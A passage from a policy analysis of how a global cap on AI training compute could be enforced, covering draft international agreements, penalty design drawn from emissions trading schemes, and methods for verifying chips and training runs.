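None of this was tested in practice. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, and the formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. The diplomatic objection matters for any cap with country quotas, because a country that never agreed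 to its quota has little reason to help enforce it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that countries would join voluntarily, though members could pressure those that refused. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model.

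The agreement would bind states, and each state would have to control every firm and person in its jurisdiction. The United States and China would initially make up an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, while a technical body would carry out inspections. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for each run above 10^22 FLOP.

States would also have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. They would submit a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. States would be responsible for the limits, but the companies operating the clusters would supply much of the evidence by declaring what their chips were doing. Inspectors could check the declarations by rerunning some of the work.

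This division is unclear when D trains abroad. A state must report runs by any entity within its jurisdiction, so D's home country and the country with the data centre might both be responsible for the same run. Reporting it twice would do little harm, since inspectors could see that both reports described one run, but surrendering allowances for it twice under a cap would waste allowances. If neither state reported the run, inspectors at the data centre would have a good chance of noticing.

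The larger gap is that the draft limits individual training runs but not total compute. D's yearly compute would cover about 1,260 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Clusters of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents could also stay outside declared facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, such a cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it poses little threat to their training limit. But 10,000 owners with 16 each would have 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than D has, and a cap on total use would miss all of them.

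One optional clause comes closer to a cap by letting the Executive Council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, but it has no rule for dividing that limit among countries or manufacturers. Taiwan makes most of these chips and might not be able to join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Anyone setting a production cap would also have to decide whether Taiwan, TSMC or the countries buying the chips would hold the allowances.

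### The draft global compute cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also proposes binding states, which would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP. Despite the treaty's name, these thresholds apply to each system separately.

States would report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would also promise to negotiate a protocol for independent inspections and an international agency to verify compliance. Until those negotiations succeeded, countries would have to rely largely on each other's figures and their own intelligence services. Each state would also decide which of its firms had to report, so a cloud provider might have the duty in one country and a developer in another.

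The definition of a FLOP could also create a gap. The treaty defines it as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave out most of a modern training run. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under an international cap, countries that used different definitions would surrender different numbers of allowances for the same computation.

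### Whether more layers catch more errors

The argument for several layers of checks is that one record can expose a mistake in another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining technical limits on chips, tracking of chips and users, and legal rules to make violations detectable. Scher and colleagues would supplement operators' declarations with cameras, power measurements, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

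This works only if the checks fail independently. Suppose a provider hides 50 million chip-hours, and a check of its bills and a check of its electricity use would each miss 20% of them. If the errors are unrelated, only 4%, or 2 million chip-hours, go undetected. If both checks rely on the same false log, the second adds nothing and 10 million go undetected.

One objection to layered checks is that they blur responsibility. An auditor who knows that someone else will look may look less carefully. In an invented example, if each of two checks missed half of the hidden hours, 25% would escape both, which is worse than one careful check that missed 20%. With no compute cap in force, nobody can measure whether the benefit of a second check outweighs the loss of care. The objection is stronger against shared liability, where each firm can hope that the other will pay, than against shared reporting,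 where the regulator can punish each firm for its own false record.

Layers also cost money, and small firms would pay the most per chip-hour. Three audits at $5 million each would add about 1.7 cents to each of D's chip-hours. A start-up that used 1 million chip-hours and paid for three much simpler audits at $200,000 each would pay 60 cents per chip-hour. A regulator could spare the start-up most of this cost by using the cloud provider's record as the start-up's report unless the start-up disputed the figure.

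## How the penalty for a shortfall sets the strength of a cap

A regulator can use good records to find out that a holder is short of allowances, but the holder also needs a reason to buy the ones it lacks. If the penalty for a shortfall is less than the price of the missing allowances, a profit-maximising firm will pay the penalty and use the compute anyway. Total use will then exceed the cap.

### The parts of a penalty

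Suppose Developer D needs 876 million allowances for the year but surrenders only 800 million, so its shortfall is 76 million. The simplest penalty is a fine for each missing allowance. At $5 each, D would pay $380 million. Under a make-good duty, D would also owe the missing 76 million allowances next year. Some regulators multiply the amount owed. With a multiplier of four, D would owe 304 million allowances.

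If the regulator cancels the extra 228 million allowances, the whole industry has fewer to use, which tightens the cap, but if it auctions them again, only D loses.

The regulator can also publish D's name or suspend its right to trade. It's hard to put a price on either. Publication probably hurts a company that is about to sell shares more than one that few people have heard of. A suspension should stop D from selling allowances but not from buying them, because D needs them to cover its shortfall.

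### When compliance pays

Let p be the price of an allowance, F the fine for each missing one, and q the probability that the regulator detects the shortfall. Buying an allowance costs p, and going without one costs qF on average. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will therefore comply only if:

p ≤ qF

Suppose an allowance costs $2, the fine is $5 per missing allowance and the regulator detects 30% of shortfalls. The expected fine is $1.50, so D gains an average of 50 cents for every allowance it doesn't buy, or $38 million on its shortfall of 76 million.

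If every holder faced the same odds, none would pay more than $1.50 for an allowance, so the market price couldn't stay at $2. Firms would use as much compute as they wanted at $1.50, whatever the cap. A fixed fine with no duty to make up the shortfall therefore acts as a price ceiling.

Now suppose that D also owes m allowances next year for each missing one. Let d be the value today of a dollar next year, say 95 cents, and assume that the allowance price stays the same. If the regulator catches D, each missing allowance costs it F + dmp. D complies if:

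p ≤ q(F + dmp)

Rearranging gives:

p(1 − qdm) ≤ qF

The make-good duty costs D more as the price of allowances rises, but the fine stays at $5. The table shows the highest allowance price at which D still does better by complying, with the same fine and detection probability as before.

| Allowances owed later for each missing one (m) | qdm | Highest price at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|
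| 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| 1 | 0.285 | $2.10 |
| 2 | 0.57 | $3.49 |
| 3 | 0.855 | $10.34 |
| 4 | 1.14 | No limit |

Once qdm reaches 1, the left side of the condition is zero or negative, and complying is cheaper than falling short at any allowance price. With a multiplier of four, D would save $2 by going without an allowance but would expect to lose $1.50 in fines and $2.28 in later allowances, a total of $3.78. The smallest multiplier that removes the limit in this example is 1/(qd), or about 3.5.

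A regulator can get a similar result by tying the fine to the allowance price. If the fine is k times the price, the condition without a make-good duty becomes qk ≥ 1, which does not depend on the price. At a detection probability of 30%, a fine of four times the price meets this condition however expensive allowances become, while a fine of three times the price never does.

These examples assume that D tries to hide its shortfall. If D instead reports honestly but surrenders too few allowances, detection is certain, and a one-for-one make-good duty turns the shortfall into a loan. D borrows an allowance this year, returns one next year and pays the fine as interest. Waiting a year saves D 5% of the allowance's price, so with a $5 fine it would borrow only if allowances cost more than $100.

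### When the condition fails

A make-good duty deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to have to meet it. If D thinks there's a 50% chance that the government will repeal the cap within a year, the expected cost of its debt halves, and a multiplier of four deters it no more than a multiplier of two would with no chance of repeal. In the example above, a 13% chance of repeal is enough to bring back a price ceiling. Firms with large debts would also have a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

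Insolvency weakens every financial penalty, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If the regulator caught D in the $2 example with a multiplier of four, D would owe a $380 million fine and allowances worth $608 million. But if D had only $100 million left to lose, its expected loss would be at most $30 million, less than the $152 million it saved by not buying allowances.

A firm that expects a decisive gain from being first is harder to deter. It could outbid others for allowances instead of cheating, but late in the year there may be none for sale, or it may not want rivals to notice how much it is buying. It may also believe that by next year it will be so rich that the fine won't matter, or too important for its government to punish. A larger multiplier won't deter a firm that never expects to repay. The regulator would have to catch it during the year and cut off its compute.

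### Penalties in six emissions schemes

Existing carbon and sulphur markets use most of these penalties in different combinations.

| Scheme | Fine per missing allowance | Allowances owed later per missing one | Further sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS | €100, adjusted for inflation | 1 | Publication, bans on airlines and ships |
| US Acid Rain Program | $2,000, adjusted for inflation | 1 | Other fines for the same violation |
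| California | None at first | 4 | Separate violations if the firm still doesn't surrender |
| RGGI (north-eastern US states) | Each state decides | 3 | Each state decides |
| South Korea | Up to 3 times the average price | 0 | Extra charges for late payment |
| China, 2024 rules | 5 to 10 times the recent price | 1, if the firm doesn't correct the shortfall | Publication, possible shutdown |

Article 16 of the emissions trading directive (European Union, 2024) sets the fine and requires the operator to surrender the missing allowances the following year. It also allows countries to turn away a shipping company's ships if the company fails to surrender enough allowances for two or more periods in a row. Under Article 15, an operator without a satisfactory verified report can't transfer allowances.

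The €100 fine alone would be a weak deterrent, because the price of an EU allowance can exceed it, as it briefly did in February 2023. But an operator that openly fell short would also have to make good the shortfall, so it would save only a year's interest on the allowance. At a steady price and a 5% discount rate, an allowance would have to cost more than €2,000 before that saving exceeded the fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) made the fine close to automatic in a case about two Swedish companies that held enough allowances at the deadline but hadn't surrendered them in time. It ruled that they still owed the full fine and that national courts couldn't reduce it.

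The Acid Rain Program, which began limiting sulphur dioxide from American power stations in 1995, had a much larger fine relative to the price of allowances. The statute, on the US government's GovInfo site, sets the fine at $2,000 per ton of excess emissions and makes it payable without any demand from the regulator. Allowances mostly cost less than $200 in the 1990s. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015), the agency also deducts allowances to offset the excess. Most power stations had instruments in their chimneys that measured emissions continuously, so a shortfall was nearly certain to be detected, and compliance was close to perfect.

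California relies on the multiplier. Under the California Code of Regulations, a firm owes four allowances for every one it is missing. If the firm doesn't meet that obligation, section 96014 counts each missing allowance as a separate violation and adds another violation for each one every 45 days. A firm that was a million allowances short could run up millions of violations within months.

RGGI, a carbon market for power stations, makes firms surrender three allowances for each missing one, according to IETA's *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Third Program Review* (2025). Under the rules summarised by RGGI (2013), this "treble damages" provision applies only at the end of each three-year period. A power station that falls short in the first or second year faces ordinary state penalties. Three-year periods would be riskier under a compute cap, since a developer could train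 several generations of models before the main penalty applied.

South Korea's regulator has discretion over the penalty for a shortfall. Under the *Act on the Allocation and Trading of Greenhouse-Gas Emission Permits*, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, it "may" charge up to three times the year's average allowance price. At the average market price of 9,238 won in ICAP's *Comparer les systèmes*, the maximum would be 27,714 won a tonne, or about $20. The penalty provisions don't require firms to make up the shortfall later, so if the regulator charged less than the price of an allowance, firms would profit from openly falling short.

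### China's small fines and large fines

China has tried both very small and very large fines. Under its first national rules, a firm that fell short paid between 20,000 and 30,000 yuan, however many allowances were missing. The Xuchang Ecology and Environment Bureau's *许昌宏伟热力有限公司在全国碳市场履约周内未按时足额清缴配额* describes a heating company that owed 437,403 allowances for 2019 and 2020 and surrendered 411,949. The bureau fined it 22,500 yuan, less than 1 yuan for each of the 25,454 missing allowances, when allowances cost around 50 yuan each.

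A power station in nearby Yuzhou surrendered all its free allowances but was still 107,299 short, according to the Xuchang Ecology and Environment Bureau's *禹州市6月份 某电厂涉温室气体排放案*. The maximum fine would have come to about 0.28 yuan for each missing allowance. If a firm failed to correct its shortfall, the old rules also cut its next year's allocation by the same amount, so the firm would in effect have been borrowing allowances from the next year, with the fine as a very low rate of interest.

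A 2024 regulation from China's State Council, *碳排放权交易管理暂行条例*, replaced these rules and raised the fine to between five and ten times the average allowance price in the month before the deadline. Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* reports that a company in Ningxia then had to pay 424 million yuan for a shortfall in 2023, more than 14,000 times the old maximum.

China changed the penalty again in October 2026. China Daily's *Noncompliant emitting entities face stiffer fines* (2026) reports a first fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan, followed by up to ten times a market-linked price if the firm still doesn't comply. The newspaper calls this tougher, but the first fine is higher than before only for small shortfalls and is lower for large ones. At 70 yuan a tonne, a firm that was 1,000 tonnes short would have paid between 350,000 and 700,000 yuan under the 2024 rules, and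 now pays at least 1 million. A firm that was a million tonnes short would have paid at least 350 million yuan. Its first fine is now at most 5 million, or 5 yuan a tonne, and it faces the much larger fine only if it still doesn't comply. At the same price, the maximum first fine is below the old minimum for any shortfall above about 14,300 tonnes.

### What compliance rates can't reveal

Reported compliance is very high in almost every scheme. The European Commission puts it at over 99% for the EU ETS. In RGGI's first three-year period, about 97% of power stations complied. China's environment ministry put compliance in the first cycle of China's scheme at 99.5% of the allowances due, even though the fine was trivial.

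As that last figure suggests, high compliance isn't necessarily the result of high fines. Chinese firms received allowances in proportion to their output, so many had little to buy. DICP's *2024年四季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2025), a market review by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics, explains that China also limits a firm's compliance gap to 20% and excuses gas-fired units from covering theirs. A firm that emits far more than its allocation can therefore comply without covering the whole difference. Officials can also put pressure on state-owned companies in ways that don't appear in a schedule of fines.

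Low allowance prices also make compliance cheap. A government that started with a generous compute cap might see years of full compliance and learn very little about whether its penalty would deter shortfalls once allowances became scarce.

### Stranlund on hidden shortfalls

The penalties in the table mostly punish firms that admit to a shortfall. In a case about a German sugar producer, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) ruled that the €100 fine doesn't apply when an operator surrenders enough allowances to match its verified report and officials later discover that it emitted more. EU countries have to set their own penalties for such under-reporting. A high fine for admitted shortfalls could encourage firms to lie if the penalty for a false report is small.

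Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, show that in a competitive market each firm gains the same amount from one more missing permit. This holds even for a firm that finds it expensive to cut emissions, because it can buy a permit at the same price as everyone else. The regulator therefore has no reason to audit that firm more often, if audits cost the same and work equally well at each firm. Applied to compute, this means that a regulator would do better to choose which developers to audit by how easily they can hide chips than by how much they demand them.

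In *Enforcing Emissions Trading when Emissions Permits are Bankable* (2005), Stranlund, Costello and Chávez find that when firms can save permits for later, a regulator can't make up for weak monitoring by imposing a high penalty for excess emissions. Such a penalty might even require more monitoring. They recommend a high penalty for false reports, tied to the permit price. If the regulator detects 30% of false reports, being caught has to cost at least 3.3 times the permit price (1/0.3), which is $6.67 when permits cost $2 and $20 when they cost $6. A fixed penalty of $10 would therefore be high enough at a permit price of $2 but too low at $6.

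China's 2024 rules punish false data separately. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Releases Carbon Allowance Trading Regulations* (2024), a firm can be fined five to ten times its illicit earnings and lose between half and all of its free allowances for the next period. The executives responsible can also be fined.

In *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs* (2006), Murphy and Stranlund tested the theory with paid volunteers who acted as firms, traded permits and faced random audits. Tougher enforcement reduced violations, but a rise in the permit price offset part of the effect. People who cheated less needed more permits, which raised the price and made cheating more rewarding. A compute regulator that tested its penalty at today's allowance price would miss this effect, because better enforcement would raise the price.

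Another of their experiments, *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights* (2007), mostly supported the prediction that a firm's costs don't affect how much it cheats. But participants who needed to buy permits cheated more than those who had some to sell, which the theory doesn't predict. Perhaps spending money on a permit feels worse than giving up the chance to sell one. If companies behave similarly, auditors should pay more attention to holders that are short of allowances before the deadline.

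Murphy, Stranlund and Spraggon later let participants save permits for future rounds. In *An Experimental Analysis of Compliance in Dynamic Emissions Markets* (2011), high penalties for permit shortfalls had little deterrent effect, and the main difficulty was getting people to report honestly. Participants in these experiments had far less at stake than an AI company would, and they had no lawyers or lobbyists. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how penalties and prices interact than of how large a real fine should be.

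### RECLAIM and the price spike of 2000

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) shows how a cap can fail even when the regulator can see the shortfall. The air-quality district for the Los Angeles area started it in 1994 to limit nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides from factories and power stations. For years the district issued more credits than firms needed. Credits were cheap, so many power stations put off installing pollution controls. Each credit was valid for only one year, so firms couldn't save a surplus.

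The number of credits fell every year, and by 1999 the surplus of nitrogen oxide credits was almost gone. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, older power stations around Los Angeles ran far more than usual, and the price of credits rose from around $4,000 a ton in 1999 to around $40,000. Total nitrogen oxide emissions exceeded that year's credits by nearly a fifth. AES, which owned several of the power stations, agreed to pay about $17 million over its excess emissions.

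RECLAIM had a one-for-one make-good duty, since the district could deduct a firm's excess from its next allocation. But the compliance condition above assumes a steady price, and a multiplier that seems to remove every price ceiling in a calm market can fail during a temporary spike. Suppose credits cost $40,000 and a firm expected them to fall back to $4,000 the following year. With certain detection and a 5% discount, owing a credit later would cost the firm only $3,800 today, so the fine would have to be at least $36,200 a ton to make buying a credit now worthwhile. Even with a multiplier of four, the fine would have to be at least $24,800.

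Larger fines couldn't have created more credits either. Power stations needed time to install controls, and switching them off risked blackouts. The cap had become too expensive, so in May 2001 the district took the large power stations out of the main trading market and let them pay $15,000 a ton for excess emissions. This acted as a price ceiling, well under half the previous year's price, and meant the cap no longer strictly limited those stations' emissions. The district spent the money on cutting pollution elsewhere.

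A compute cap might face the same pressure. Chips are easier to switch off than power stations, so D could always stop research jobs to stay within its allowances. But if hospitals and banks depended on D's models, a government would hesitate to shut those models down in December. Firms that expected the government to give in would buy fewer allowances, which would make a shortfall more likely. The regulator could hold some allowances in reserve and require holders to surrender allowances every quarter, so that shortfalls showed up before the end of the year.

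### When a price ceiling helps

Los Angeles introduced its ceiling in an emergency, but a government can have good reasons to plan one. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares fixing the price of an activity with fixing its quantity when the government doesn't know what cuts will cost. Fixing the price lets the quantity go wrong, and fixing the quantity lets the cost go wrong. The better choice depends on which mistake does more damage:

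Advantage of a fixed price = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the cost of cuts, c is how quickly the cost of one more cut rises as firms make deeper cuts, and b is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as use grows. A fixed price is better than a cap when c is larger than b. Greater uncertainty increases the advantage of the better option but doesn't change which option is better.

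Suppose a government caps compute at 131 billion chip-hours and expects allowances to cost $2 per chip-hour, which is also the harm it expects from the last chip-hour. Demand turns out to be stronger than expected, so the price under a strict cap would be $3. With a price ceiling of $2, firms use another 10 billion chip-hours, each worth an average of $2.50 to them after all costs except allowances. Society gains if those extra chip-hours cause an average of less than $2.50 of harm each.

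| Harm from each extra chip-hour | Average harm | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $2 | $2.00 | Gain of $5 billion |
| Rises from $2 to $3 | $2.50 | No gain or loss |
| Rises from $2 to $6 | $4.00 | Loss of $15 billion |

Many economists favour price ceilings for carbon because its harm resembles the case in the first row. The climate responds to emissions that build up over decades, so an extra million tonnes this year hardly changes the damage done by the next tonne. In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976), Roberts and Spence propose combining permits with a deliberately limited penalty for exceeding them. Firms would face a cap in ordinary years and a known maximum price in years when cutting emissions is unusually expensive.

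If harm jumps once compute use passes a certain level, a price ceiling that lets use pass that level defeats the purpose of the cap. Suppose using more than 135 billion chip-hours a year would cause a $1 trillion disaster. A cap of 131 billion would prevent it, but the $2 ceiling would let use reach 141 billion. Firms would pay $20 billion for the extra 10 billion chip-hours and cause 50 times that amount in damage.

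The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the limit is. If it were equally likely to be anywhere between 100 billion and 200 billion chip-hours, each extra chip-hour in that range would add the same expected harm, $10. A price ceiling could then work well, as long as it was near $10 instead of $2. Researchers disagree about whether such a limit exists, and total compute may not be what triggers the harm. A ceiling is acceptable if AI risk grows gradually with use, but not if it jumps suddenly at a fairly predictable level. Calero's plan for a rising tax below a hard limit on each company is one way to hedge between these two possibilities.

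A make-good duty also repairs less of the harm from excess compute than from excess carbon. If a power station emits a million tonnes too many this year and a million fewer next year, the climate ends up almost where it would have been. But if D uses 76 million chip-hours too many to train a dangerous model, surrendering 304 million allowances next year doesn't remove the model. The multiplier helps a government prevent such a model only if it deters D beforehand.

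A government that wants a price ceiling can sell extra allowances at a fixed price. California Air Resources Board regulations provide for such "price ceiling sales", and state law requires California to spend the money on cutting at least as many tonnes of emissions elsewhere. A low fine is a worse way to set a ceiling, because the price each firm expects to pay then depends on how likely the regulator is to catch it. If the fine is $5 for each hour above the cap, a developer whose chips are easy to count might expect to pay $4.50 an hour, while one that hides its chips well might expect to pay 50 cents.

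## Enforcing the penalty against each kind of holder

A penalty deters a holder only if it comes soon enough to matter, the regulator can detect the shortfall, and the holder can pay. Chip makers, cloud providers, developers and states differ on all three conditions.

Suppose Developer D surrenders 876 million allowances but uses 10% more compute than they cover. Its overrun is 87.6 million chip-hours, which is what 10,000 H100-equivalents provide in a year.

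### Counting chips and hours

Regulators can verify how many chips a firm makes or owns more easily than what it does with them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that to check a limit on ownership, inspectors only have to establish that nobody has large undeclared clusters. If chip makers hold the allowances, most of this checking happens at the factory. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten expect that regulators could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. Regulators could watch TSMC's factories and the only three firms that produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

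Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites. Some of the 4.5 million untraced chips belong to smaller companies that researchers know about, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

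Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. D's whole overrun would fit in one site of that size. Such a site would use less than 0.1% of a cap of 131 billion chip-hours, so hiding it would hardly affect the total but would give D a real advantage over its rivals. Satellites could also miss more computing power as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years.

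A cloud provider that owes one allowance per chip-hour is fairly easy to check, as long as it has declared all its sites. Inspectors can measure chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. Baker and colleagues think many methods would work, because the chip-hour is a coarse unit and the industry already bills in it. FLOP are much harder to measure from outside, since a chip may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed.

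### Checking what the chips did

If developers hold allowances for stated purposes, inspectors also need to know which jobs the chips ran. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes a way to find out without exposing trade secrets. Devices on the network cables turn all the traffic in and out of the servers into short digital fingerprints and send only these to the inspectors, while D keeps the underlying data. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and D must supply the matching data inside a sealed facility. Computers belonging to each side rerun the job there, compare the results and release only the verdict.

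Inspectors wouldn't need to rerun many jobs to catch regular cheating. If D mislabelled 1% of its jobs, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job (1 − 0.99^300). The same calculation would apply to Christoph's random audits.

None of this is ready to use against a determined cheat. Cankaya published the design as a draft for criticism, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them. Ordinary auditors could start sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want them to see how a company divides its compute and to interview its staff. But they consider the two most demanding levels of audit not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within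 days or weeks, which makes annual audits a poor fit.

Whistleblowers could reveal what meters miss, and encouraging them requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues found that developers had named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, all older models. An undeclared data centre would also involve builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the fines they help it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A fine of $5 for each of D's missing allowances would total $438 million, so an employee who exposed the overrun could earn at least $44 million on those terms.

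Such rewards might tempt people to invent allegations, so the regulator should pay only for those it has independently confirmed. It's also unclear how well whistleblowing works against a small, loyal team, and teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. At chip makers and cloud providers, by contrast, inspectors could interview only the most relevant employees, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000.

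### Mistakes and cheating

Checks can also raise false alarms about honest firms. One method that Baker and colleagues describe compares the chip-hours on the meters with the number that the declared jobs should have needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable share of the peak)

D's own 15,000 chips run for 131.4 million chip-hours a year at a fifth of their peak speed. If inspectors assume that a competent firm would achieve a quarter, they will calculate that D's jobs needed only 105.1 million chip-hours. The other 26.3 million will look suspicious, although D has hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a realistic speed and helping slower firms to reach it. A plain cap on chip-hours avoids the problem, because D owes an allowance for each chip-hour however efficient its software is.

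Failed reruns can also be ambiguous. If D can't supply the data behind a fingerprint, Cankaya would count that as a failure by D. But if D supplies the data and the rerun gives a different result, D may have lied about the job, or a chip or the checking software may have malfunctioned. If one honest job in 100,000 failed this way, inspectors who reran a million jobs would get about ten false alarms. Ten failures therefore wouldn't show that D had lied, though a thousand would be hard to explain by malfunctions alone. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn how often it goes wrong, and to agree on a procedure for attributing each failure to error or malice. The paper doesn't work out that procedure, which may be the hardest part.

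Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could have the chips switched off while they investigate. If all of D's chips were paused for a week, D would lose 16.8 million chip-hours, worth $33.6 million at a rent of $2.00 per chip-hour. D would have a strong claim to compensation if it turned out to be innocent.

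When D rents the chips, investigators must also decide whether D or its cloud provider is to blame. Baker and colleagues would require the provider to report violations it notices. Investigators would then suspect D if the provider reported D, and both D and the provider if the provider failed to report something it should have noticed.

The law can make intent matter less. D could owe the missing allowances whatever the cause, and a large fine only if it knowingly filed false reports. In the EU's carbon market, firms that surrender too few allowances already owe a fine without proof of bad faith. By contrast, the EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model only if it broke the AI Act's rules "intentionally or negligently", according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 101*.

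### The AI Act's fine and D's overrun

No existing law fines developers for exceeding a compute cap, but the EU AI Act indicates how large a fine legislators have been willing to accept. Its maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose the same maximum applied to D's overrun. At $2.00 per chip-hour, the extra chips cost $175.2 million to rent. D presumably values the compute at more than that, or it wouldn't pay the rent. If allowances also cost $2 each, D saves another $175.2 million by not buying them. The table shows the maximum fine for D as a large developer and as a young one running the same fleet on investors' money. The turnovers are invented, and the table assumes for simplicity that a euro is worth a dollar.

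| | Large developer | Young developer |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in the previous year | $20 billion | $100 million |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $3 million |
| Maximum fine | $600 million | $15 million |
| Rental cost of the overrun | $175.2 million | $175.2 million |
| Maximum fine per missing allowance | $6.85 | $0.17 |

The young developer could pay the maximum fine and still be far better off than if it had bought the allowances. The maximum exceeds the rental cost only when turnover is above $5.84 billion. If the regulator detects 30% of overruns, even the large developer's expected fine is $180 million, barely more than the allowances would have cost. The maximum also stays the same if D doubles its overrun, and the Commission would often charge less because it has to keep each fine proportionate.

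Turnover is a poor measure of a developer's compute. D's fleet would cost about $1.75 billion a year to rent, whether or not D has any customers. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, reads the 3% as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a lab in a group with $300 billion in turnover could be fined $9 billion for the same overrun that costs the young developer $15 million.

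If a legislator instead set the maximum at the cost of the developer's largest training run, D's fine could not exceed $87.6 million, half of what it saved, even if all 43.8 million chip-hours of its final training went into one run. A fine for each missing allowance fits a cap better than either maximum, because it grows with the overrun.

### Holders that can't pay

Raising the fine doesn't help if the holder is judgment-proof, meaning it has no money to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof and whether their industry is too big to fail. These problems call for different remedies, because a young firm may gamble if it would go bankrupt anyway, while a large one may do so because it expects the government to rescue it.

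Nvidia and the largest cloud companies could pay a fine of several hundred million dollars. Smaller clouds may have borrowed heavily to buy their chips, and their lenders may have first claim on those chips. D may be unable to pay because it owns so little. Its 15,000 chips would be worth $450 million new at $30,000 each, a 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use for the H100. That would just cover the $438 million fine, but used chips would sell for less, and other creditors might claim them before the regulator could. If a developer rented everything, the regulator could seize only its software and models.

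A deposit would secure the money in advance. To cover a $5 fine on a 10% overrun, D would have to put up $438 million, a quarter of its yearly rent. Few young developers could spare that much, so the deposit would protect the cap partly by keeping them out of the market. If developers settled their accounts every week, the regulator could ask for far less, such as $33.6 million, the value of a week of D's allowances.

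The law could also attach the debt to the business, so that anyone who bought D's models or laboratory out of bankruptcy would first have to surrender the missing allowances. D's investors would then have a reason to check its allowance account before putting in more money.

### A training run that ends before the accounts close

Companies in carbon markets surrender their allowances after the year ends. In ETS2, for example, the deadline is the end of the following May. Suppose a compute cap follows the same calendar, and D starts a 90-day training run on 20,000 H100-equivalents on 1 January. The run uses 43.2 million chip-hours and finishes at the end of March, but D doesn't have to surrender allowances for it until 14 months later.

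If D then falls short, punishing it takes longer still. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court of Justice can later cancel or change the fine. These are sensible protections against unfair penalties, but D could sell access to the model for years and use it to help build the next one before these steps are finished.

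Quarterly settlement would still come after this run. A stricter rule would require D to surrender allowances before it uses the chips. D would transfer a week's allowances, 3.36 million for this run, to a registry, and its cloud provider would continue the run only while D had a positive balance. If the balance ran out, the provider would pause the run, and D could resume from its last saved copy of the model after buying more allowances. A shortfall on declared chips could then not exceed a week's use.

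D would buy the run's $86.4 million worth of allowances about 15 months sooner on average. At 5% a year, paying early would cost D less than $6 million in interest.

Surrender before use would be simplest for chip makers, since the regulator could require an allowance for each chip before it leaves the factory. It would also work for cloud providers that hold the allowances themselves, though someone outside the company would have to enforce a shutdown. D's own 15,000 chips present the same difficulty. Meters inside the chips could shut them down automatically, but until such meters exist, an inspector would need access to the building's power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

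Nobody surrenders allowances in advance for a data centre they haven't declared, so this rule wouldn't replace the search for hidden chips.

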